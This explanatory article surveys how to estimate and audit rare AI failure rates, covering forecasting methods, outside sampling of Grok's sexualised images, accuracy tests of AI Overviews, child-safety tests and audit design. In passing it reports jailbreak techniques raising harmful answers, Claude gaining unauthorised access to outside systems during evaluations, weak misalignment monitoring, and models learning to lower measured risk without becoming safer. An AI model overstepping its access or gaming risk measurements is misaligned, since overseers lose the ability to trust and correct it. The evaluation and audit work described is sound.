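Fuzzers adapt too, which can bias estimates of the remaining risk. Böhme's first evaluation ran an adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found reasonably little bias. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. The paper offers corrections for software, but they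 would be hard to apply to a team of people whose changes of approach follow no fixed rule.

The estimate can also be too high, because one test often reveals several new types at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects for this by counting the tests that contain a once-seen type instead of the types themselves. If one long conversation revealed eight of the 12 types and four other conversations revealed one each, the estimate would fall from 12/5,000 to 5/5,000, or 0.1%. On eight programs, this correction reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

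None of these corrections covers failures that the testers could never have produced. Böhme's example is a phone app that fails only when the battery is low, tested by a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery. Similarly, a red team that writes only in English can't estimate the chance of a new failure in Hindi.

### Forecasting the worst query

Red teams can test thousands of queries, while a popular chatbot receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. Their method forecasts how dangerous the worst query will be in a set much larger than the one tested:

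1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of queries that would score higher than each one.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

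A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A company that ran the 1,000 test queries once each would probably have seen no failures.

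Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether they could use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested four of the company's models with machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

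The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

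They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across all queries can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one. A company could test any one of those queries thousands of times, probably find nothing, and still face a widely publicized failure after release.

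The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but they had no data to check this. Angell and colleagues extrapolated even less far than Jones and colleagues, using estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to model the worst risk among the rest.

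A later test on real users' prompts was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model's answer to WildChat prompts marked as toxic began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

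Jones and colleagues identify two ways the forecast can fail. The line may bend beyond the tested range, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test set may also lack a rare and especially dangerous kind of input, which makes the forecast too low. If one query in 10,000 is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 real queries would contain about ten. This second problem may explain why the method did better on the machine-written requests. The researchers generated those for each substance from a single instruction, so they were probably much more alike than real users' prompts.

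Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, both artificial, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model as little as possible typically reduced the error about threefold. The training requires scores for a large set of prompts, so it is most useful to a company that expects to make many forecasts from small samples. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for instance by failing later in its answer.

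### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A forecast of the worst query doesn't give the average failure rate over all queries. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied something closer to that rate, the probability that a model produces a particular output when inputs are drawn at random from a known distribution. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost certainly have missed a one-in-a-billion output. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

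One group of methods searched for inputs that triggered the output, then corrected for the search by weighting each triggering input by its probability in the known distribution divided by its probability of turning up in the search. This is importance sampling again, but over many possible inputs instead of the answers to one prompt. The other group recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimated how often those values would reach the range that produces the output, without needing to find a triggering input. Both groups were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and the search methods were the most accurate.

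Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate frequency this way if someone can calculate the weights. Nobody can do that for human testers, because a company might be able to estimate how often users type a given prompt, but not how likely its testers were to think of it.

Searching also fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests and found that the search methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a company wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu introduced a scoring rule that handles zeros and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

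Their own method works on the model's internal values and approaches the rare output in stages. If there are eight stages, and one case in ten gets through each, the overall probability is one in 100 million. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the best earlier method based on internal values, but they varied more from one output to another. The older method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. An overestimate is the safer mistake for a company claiming that a failure is rare.

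Both papers used the same three models, which had one, two and four layers and were tiny compared with commercial chatbots. The output was always a single token, and the inputs were artificial strings in which each token was independent of the others. A harmful reply may be hundreds of tokens long, and the words in a real prompt depend on one another. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate more realistic inputs, but the estimate would then be only as good as that model's imitation of real users.

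## What can outsiders measure without the company's logs?

Outsiders can measure how often a system produces harmful outputs if its outputs are public. Most chatbots answer in private, but xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where users ask it to create or edit images and it posts the results publicly.

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress real women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

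### A random sample of Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and early January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 (0.5%) that were likely to show children. Applying these rates to all the images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 likely to show children. The Decoder reproduces the counts in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

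Each sampled image represents about 231 others. If the 101 images follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval for the expected count is about 82 to 123, and multiplying by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. The estimate for all sexualised images is much more precise, at 2.97 to 3.03 million.

These ranges cover only sampling error, and classification probably adds more uncertainty. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center used an AI tool to identify sexualised images. The Center's definition included any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photo would count.

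Moderate grading errors don't change the result much for a category this common. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected share would be 69% instead of 65%. Errors matter more for the estimate for children. If the tool wrongly flagged one image in 1,000 and nobody checked, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. If it missed half the real cases, the true number would be twice as high. Reviewers can remove false alarms by checking the 101 flagged images, but to find missed cases they would have to search the other 19,899.

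A second sample gave a much lower figure for children than the Center's 0.5%. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images collected from December 25 to January 1. A Google model classified 2% of them as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample (95% interval about 0.10% to 0.21%).

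The two samples cover different periods, and only two of Bouchaud's eight days came after Musk's post. The definitions also differ. Bouchaud collected images without filtering by content but doesn't describe the sample as random, and some of the images may be closely related, since several of the report's examples came from replies to a single post. Applying Bouchaud's percentage to the Center's 4.6 million images would give about 7,000 images of children instead of 23,000, but this assumes users made the same requests before and after the surge.

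### What the images leave out

The Center did not examine the prompts or original photos. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center therefore couldn't tell which images were edits of real photos, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. So the 3 million figure is not a count of non-consensual images.

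Without the prompts, researchers also can't calculate how often Grok refused, because the 65% is a share of the images it posted, not of the requests it received. The posted images could look the same even if Grok had refused nine out of ten requests for sexualised images. But requests on X are public too, so outsiders could match a random sample of them to Grok's replies. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for images. When people called on Grok in reply to another post, 97.5% of the time they hadn't written the original post. That makes lack of consent a serious concern, although the figure covers all kinds of requests.

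Both estimates of the number of images also depend on the total. Conger and colleagues took their total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. Adding two days at the earlier average brings that total to about 4.47 million, within roughly 3% of the Center's. A 3% error in the total would change the estimate for children by about 700 images, much less than the sampling error.

The Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center estimated 3 million sexualised images in total, of which almost 2 million showed women, according to the Independent, so the two estimates for women are close. For the Times estimate, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to identify women and one to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Their sample was 26 times as large as the Center's, but a larger sample reduces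 only sampling error, and the two estimates would still differ if the graders applied different standards.

Outsiders can also undercount harmful outputs if they collect posts late. By January 15, only 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, so a researcher who began collecting that day would have missed the rest.

Other published figures can't give a rate, either because the denominator is missing or because the researchers selected the cases. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on December 31 "in the observed image stream". By comparison, the Center's estimate averages 190 sexualised images a minute, but Copyleaks used a narrower definition and counted on the first day of the surge. Nobody can scale up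 its count without knowing what share of Grok's images it observed. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% targeted women. Because the researchers selected only abusive requests, their sample can't show how common such requests are.

All of these figures cover Grok's public account. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material, found that people had also used Grok's separate app to generate sexual images of children. Outsiders can't sample what users make privately in the app. Even public sampling depends partly on the platform's cooperation. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into such images. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal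 was pending when the Center published its Grok estimates.

### Who said the cases were isolated?

On January 1, Grok's account told a user that there were "isolated cases" in which people had received images of minors in minimal clothing, a remark that CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of minors in minimal clothing* (2026) attributed to Grok. An advocate for survivors of sexual violence then criticised xAI for calling the cases isolated. But CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reports that xAI's own reply to a request for comment was "Legacy Media Lies".

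The remark is therefore weak evidence of what the company believed. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that Grok wrote a separate apology at a user's request, and that the feeds of xAI, X's safety team and Musk contained no official acknowledgement. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticised news outlets for treating such text as an admission, since a chatbot will write an apology if asked. xAI is responsible for what its chatbot posts, but a generated claim that harmful outputs are rare doesn't show that anyone at the company had counted the cases.

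The rates in both samples make it hard to call these images "isolated". Bouchaud's sample is the better check on that word at the time of the reply, because it ends that day. One in 670 of its images shows a girl or young woman in minimal attire. In the Center's sample, which includes the following week, about one in 200 is a sexualised image of a child.

Musk, who runs the company, later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. His claim is much narrower than the Center's estimate, which counted children in swimwear as well as nudity, so the estimate doesn't contradict him.

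### Scaling up a benchmark

Google doesn't publish the searches behind its AI Overviews, so Oumi had to choose its own questions when it tested them for the Times. It found 91% accuracy in February 2026, with a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points in either direction if that figure covers all 4,326 questions.

That margin doesn't answer Google's objection that the questions were unlike real searches, and there is good reason to accept the objection. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that the makers of the benchmark, SimpleQA, kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, which makes errors more likely. The questions also have short, factual answers, while people use Google to find websites, compare products and ask about symptoms. Overviews might be more accurate on many of those searches and less accurate on some.

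Google also objected that the benchmark contains wrong answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the benchmark are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. This suggests that the overall accuracy figure is roughly right, but 3 points is a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi's reply also doesn't address the objection about what people search for.

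Oumi's procedure narrowed the population further. When a search returned no overview, the software waited a minute and retried, up to several times, so the sample could include questions for which Google usually shows no overview. Oumi then analysed only queries whose overviews linked to specific passages that Oumi could find on the cited pages.

The 91% also covers only the answer to the question, so an overview can count as correct while getting another fact wrong. Search Engine Land describes a case in which Google gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. Oumi separately found that the cited pages supported only 67% of all the claims in the overviews.

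Oumi checked some of its AI graders' judgments by hand. For the model that looked for unsupported claims, it reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews. If each overview counted as one observation, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 11%. The 3% figure suggests Oumi counted individual claims, which would lower the bound, though claims from one overview aren't fully independent.

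Like TechSpot, other outlets multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour", while Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. That is half of what a 9% error rate on every search would produce, presumably because it assumes that only half of searches show an overview. The calculation needs three numbers:

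wrong overviews = searches × share that show an overview × error rate on those searches

Oumi's test did not measure the second or third number for ordinary searches. The table uses assumed values to show how much the result depends on those two numbers.

| Searches that show an overview | Error rate | Wrong overviews per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 51 million |
| 50% | 20% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
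| 50% | 2% | 5.7 million |
| 15% | 2% | 1.7 million |

The figure in every row is more than a million an hour, but the test can't show which is closest to the truth. Google could settle much of the argument by grading a random sample of the overviews its users see.

### Tests with simulated children

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test in which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to simulated children 41% of the time. The share rose to 82% after the testers used simple techniques to get around refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Researchers registered four accounts to 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account.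 They judged 49 of 120 initial answers harmful.

The 95% interval is about 32% to 50% if the answers were independent. If the researchers gave each account the same 30 prompts, the test covers only 30 distinct situations and the interval should be wider. The researchers chose the prompts, as in red-teaming, so the percentage measures how ChatGPT handles those prompts, not how often children receive harmful answers.

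Estimating how often children receive harmful answers would require knowing how often they send messages like the test prompts. If one in 1,000 of their messages resembled those prompts and 41% of those led to a harmful answer, about one message in 2,400 would produce one. If only one in 100,000 did, the rate would be about one in 240,000. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), and is in a much better position to measure how often children send such messages.

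The test is stronger evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian accounts received nothing during at least five days of checks after testing ended. Two failures are enough to show that parents can't count on an alert, but four accounts are too few to estimate precisely how often alerts fail, since the 95% interval for two out of four is about 7% to 93%. One account per country is also too few to show that the country made the difference.

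The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts and reached a similar conclusion. Its testers received no alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, even when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts. If 13 of these accounts were independent tests, the upper bound on the chance of an alert under the same conditions would be about 21%. The Center's researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts, which might explain why some of their alerts arrived.

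The results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate don't establish a trend either. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of 1,200 answers were harmful in the Center's 2025 test. Researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and ran each one 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface. The fall from 53% to 41% could reflect safer answers, different prompts or the protections on teenagers' accounts. Repeating the 2025 prompts through both the programming interface and teenagers' accounts would help separate these explanations.

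### Donated conversations and volunteer panels

Researchers can get data closer to ordinary use by asking people for their conversations. Some users may donate old chat logs, while others may join a panel and let researchers record their AI use for a month. Unlike WildChat, a panel can cover the products people already use.

Chat logs shared by volunteers would fill several of the gaps in tests with chosen prompts. Researchers could see what people ask, how often they ask it, and how a problem develops over several conversations. They could also interview participants about what they did next. For AI Overviews, a browser extension could record volunteers' searches, whether an overview appeared, and exactly what it said. Graders could then estimate both numbers missing from the newspaper calculations, at least for the volunteers.

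But people whom a chatbot has harmed may be more or less likely than others to volunteer their logs. Suppose one user in 1,000 has had a harmful conversation. If 10% of those users donate their logs but only 1% of everyone else does, about 1% of donors will have had one, ten times the true share. If embarrassment instead makes affected users only a fifth as likely as others to donate, the share among donors will be about one in 5,000. An appeal for stories of chatbot harm would probably overstate the share, and a general study of everyday use might understate it.

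Researchers often weight a panel to match the population's age, sex and amount of use, but people who are alike in all three may still differ in how willing they are to share an upsetting conversation. Inviting people at random helps only if most of them accept. If researchers invite 10,000 users, 2,000 agree and two of those have had a harmful conversation, the share among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.02% to 80.02%. The upper limit is implausible because it assumes that everyone who refused had a harmful conversation, but any narrower range depends on some assumption about those people. Researchers could test that assumption by paying a random subset of the people who refused to answer one anonymous question.

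People may also avoid sensitive subjects once they know someone is recording them. Old logs don't have this problem, but donors can delete conversations before handing them over. People in a severe crisis may be unable to take part, and a child would normally need permission from a parent, who might then learn what the child had discussed.

Panels are also small compared with a chatbot's traffic. If a failure affects 0.04% of users in a week, a representative panel of 2,000 people has a 45% chance of containing no affected users. To support a claim that fewer than one user in 10,000 is affected, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers with no failures among them, even without self-selection. A panel of a few thousand is better for measuring common problems, such as factual errors in search summaries.

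Researchers could also use donated conversations to measure rarer failures. They could rerun each donated request thousands of times and estimate its chance of a harmful answer, as Angell and colleagues did with benchmark queries. The average across requests would still describe only the people who donated, and the current model may behave differently from the one they used.

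## How could an independent auditor confirm a rate from private logs?

An auditor with access to a company's logs can measure things outsiders have to guess, such as what people ask a chatbot and how often it answers badly. The public still has to trust that the company handed over a complete log, that nobody manipulated the choice of sample, and that the auditor would have reported a bad result, although a well-designed audit reduces this reliance on trust.

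### An audit in five steps

Suppose a chatbot had 100 million conversations in March, and its developer says fewer than 1 in 10,000 contained a harmful answer. An auditor could test the claim like this.

| Step | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company publishes its definition of failure, the unit, the population and the period. | Redefining failure after seeing the cases | The definition may be too narrow. |
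| 2. The company commits to a complete log by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. | Changing or removing records later | The log may already be incomplete. |
| 3. A public random draw selects the sample. | Picking favourable conversations | The sample may be unlucky. |
| 4. Graders read the sample without knowing the hoped-for result. | Bending borderline decisions towards that result | Graders may all miss the same kind of failure. |
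| 5. The auditor publishes the count, the interval and the exclusions, whatever they are. | Burying a bad result | News reports may drop the qualifications. |

Suppose the auditor draws 100,000 conversations and the graders find four failures. The upper confidence bound is about 9.2 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,900, which supports the claim. A fifth failure would raise the bound to about 1 in 9,500, too high to support the claim. Because one borderline conversation can decide the result, graders who knew the target might let it influence their judgment without meaning to.

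The bound also has to allow for failures that the graders miss. If they catch 90% of known failures planted in the sample, the bound from four failures rises to about 1 in 9,800, which is too high.

### Committing to a log without publishing it

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the company publishes the hash of its March log on April 1 and removes a conversation on April 2, an auditor can detect the change because the log no longer matches the published hash.

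If the company hashed the whole log at once, the auditor would need all 100 million conversations to check the hash. With a Merkle tree, the company instead hashes each conversation separately, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove that a particular conversation is in the log, the company gives the auditor that conversation and the 27 other hashes needed to recompute the published one. Twenty-seven are enough because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so 27 rounds can cover about 134 million conversations.

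The company should add a secret random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who obtained the individual hashes could guess a short conversation, hash the guess and look for a match. The random numbers also help when a user asks the company to erase a conversation. The company can delete the text and the random number but keep the hash, so the auditor can count the conversation as deleted without learning what was in it.

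Even a few missing records can weaken the result. If 50 of the 100,000 sampled conversations are missing and the auditor counts all of them as failures, the upper bound on the rate rises from 1 in 10,900 to about 1 in 1,500. Most of the 50 were probably harmless, but the auditor can assume that only if the company had no influence over which ones went missing. Sampling soon after the conversations take place would leave fewer gaps.

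The random numbers used to pick the sample have to be generated after the log is hashed, by a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery named in advance. A company that knew the numbers beforehand could arrange the log so that the sample missed its known failures. The auditor shouldn't choose the numbers alone either. When a sample contains four failures on average, about one sample in 55 contains none, so an auditor who had the company's list of known failures could keep drawing samples until one missed them all.

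### Records that never reach the log

A hash shows that a log hasn't changed since the company published the hash, but not that the log was complete to begin with. The company may have excluded some kinds of use, or may not know where all its records are.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of test records, rather than users' conversations, for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

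Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of incidents, even if those four are typical of the rest.

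An auditor can look for omissions by secretly using the chatbot during the audit period and later checking that those conversations are in the log. If all of 300 such conversations are there, then by the rule of three the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of similar conversations are missing. But if 1 in 10,000 conversations is a failure, the developer could hide every failure by removing 0.01% of its log, and 300 harmless chats would almost certainly not reveal that. So the auditor should include conversations in which the chatbot gave a harmful answer. If 30 of those are all in the log, with the same words that the auditor saw on screen, the upper bound on the share of such conversations that the developer removes is about 10%. The test works only if the developer can't recognise the auditor's accounts.

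The auditor can also compare the number of records with figures the company produces for other purposes, such as billing. This would reveal a missing day of records, but not 10,000 missing conversations out of 100 million.

A company that knows which month the auditor will examine might run stricter filters for that month. If the company publishes a hash of its logs every day, the auditor can pick the month afterwards.

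Drawing the sample from the whole log also protects against faults in the company's own detectors. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. A rate based on that classifier's flags could have looked very low during the gap.

### What auditors of social media figures have checked

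Social media companies have published failure rates for years, and Meta paid an accounting firm to check its figures. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that show violating content, by having reviewers label a sample of views. For the third quarter of 2021, it estimated that about 0.03% of views on Facebook, or three in 10,000, showed hate speech.

When Meta began looking for an auditor in 2020, it wrote that no company should "grade its own homework". It chose EY, one of the four largest accounting firms. In May 2022, Meta reported that EY had found its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 to be fairly stated in all material respects, judged against criteria that Meta had specified. EY audited the calculation but did not rule on whether Meta's definition of hate speech was a good one or whether Meta had published the most informative figures.

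Which figure an auditor checks can matter more than whether it was calculated correctly. Meta also publishes a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before a user reported it. For hate speech, this was about 97% in late 2020. An internal document that whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 estimated that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be true. If users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, including 3,880 it found itself, the proactive rate is 97%, but 96% of the hateful posts are still up. An auditor could certify the proactive rate without anyone learning how much hate speech remains.

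YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. In April 2021, YouTube reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. If that range is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, the sample contained about 650,000 views. YouTube warned that the rate might rise temporarily after a policy change, because more videos would count as violations. An auditor comparing two periods should therefore regrade part of the older sample under the newer policy.

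Twitter estimated in its annual report for 2021 that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users, the people it could show ads to on a given day. It added that the estimate involved significant judgment and that the real number could be higher. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company in April 2022, then cited doubts about the estimate when he tried to withdraw, which led to a lawsuit.

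Much of the public argument was about sample size. According to Musk's court filings, Twitter reviewed about 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. One day's sample would be far too small, since five spam accounts out of 100 give a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 11%. A quarter's sample was large enough to test a claim of "fewer than 5%", because an observed rate of 5% gives an interval of 4.6% to 5.5%, and any observed rate below about 4.6% would support the claim.

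The harder disagreement was about what counted as spam and who could recognise it. Twitter excluded accounts it had already identified as spam from the total, so the 5% covered only the spam accounts it had missed. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, wrote in May 2022 that reviewers used private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers, and that he didn't believe outsiders could make the same estimate. An account with no photo and a string of digits in its name might look fake but belong to a real person.

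Musk's side used a public tool called Botometer in its counterclaims. Twitter replied that the same tool had earlier rated Musk's own account as highly likely to be a bot. Twitter's lawyers later told the court that two firms working for Musk had estimated rates of 5.3% and 11%. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 before a trial, so no court decided who was right.

An independent reviewer with access to the private data could have regraded Twitter's sample. At ten minutes per account, 9,000 accounts would take 1,500 hours, or about a month for ten people. This would have tested whether Twitter applied its own definition correctly. Musk could still have argued that a buyer should care about a wider category of accounts, and a second count using a wider definition would have shown how much the rate depended on that choice. Similarly, an auditor could confirm Google's "one in every 7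 million" exactly without settling whether the glue recipe should have counted.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing in AI to such an audit. METR assessed arguments about risk and did not draw its own random sample of conversations, but the reviews show how private evidence can change an assessment.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. METR says that Anthropic did neither and that the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of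 the text.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

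This last finding matters most for estimating a rate, because readers of the public version could not tell how many incidents the monitors might miss. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge this better because they saw particular failures, but they still had to rely on Anthropic's selection of examples. An auditor could avoid that by drawing a random sample.

METR's other reviews also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. But it found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. An earlier review of the same model's sabotage risk (METR, 2026) also accepted the overall rating of "very low" but found several of the supporting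 claims weak. An auditor should say both whether it agrees that a failure is rare and whether the company's sample shows this, since the claim can be true even if the sample doesn't support it.

The May review also found a counting error. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing response as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample, which makes each answer count for more. A company would make the same counting error if it treated unreadable conversations as harmless.

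### How much access does an auditor need?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The auditor relies more on what the company provides at lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest.

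They recommend the first level as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. Fortune (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access, similar to the external evaluations AI companies already use. The second level, their proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at how the company manages risk. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible and recommend research and pilots to change that.

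Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for safety and security audits in general, so applying them to a failure rate takes some interpretation. An auditor who recalculated a rate from a spreadsheet supplied by the company would probably be working at the first level. An auditor who drew and graded an independent sample from the logs would be closer to the second. Proving that the company had left no conversations out of the logs would belong near the top level, because an auditor using secret test accounts and computing bills can detect only some omissions.

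They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change, such as when the company releases a new model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but don't replace them. That seems right for failure rates, since a company needs to notice a bad update long before an auditor's next visit.

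### Can an auditor be independent of the company?

Anthropic now gives METR much deeper access than it did for the October review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories such as customer data, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

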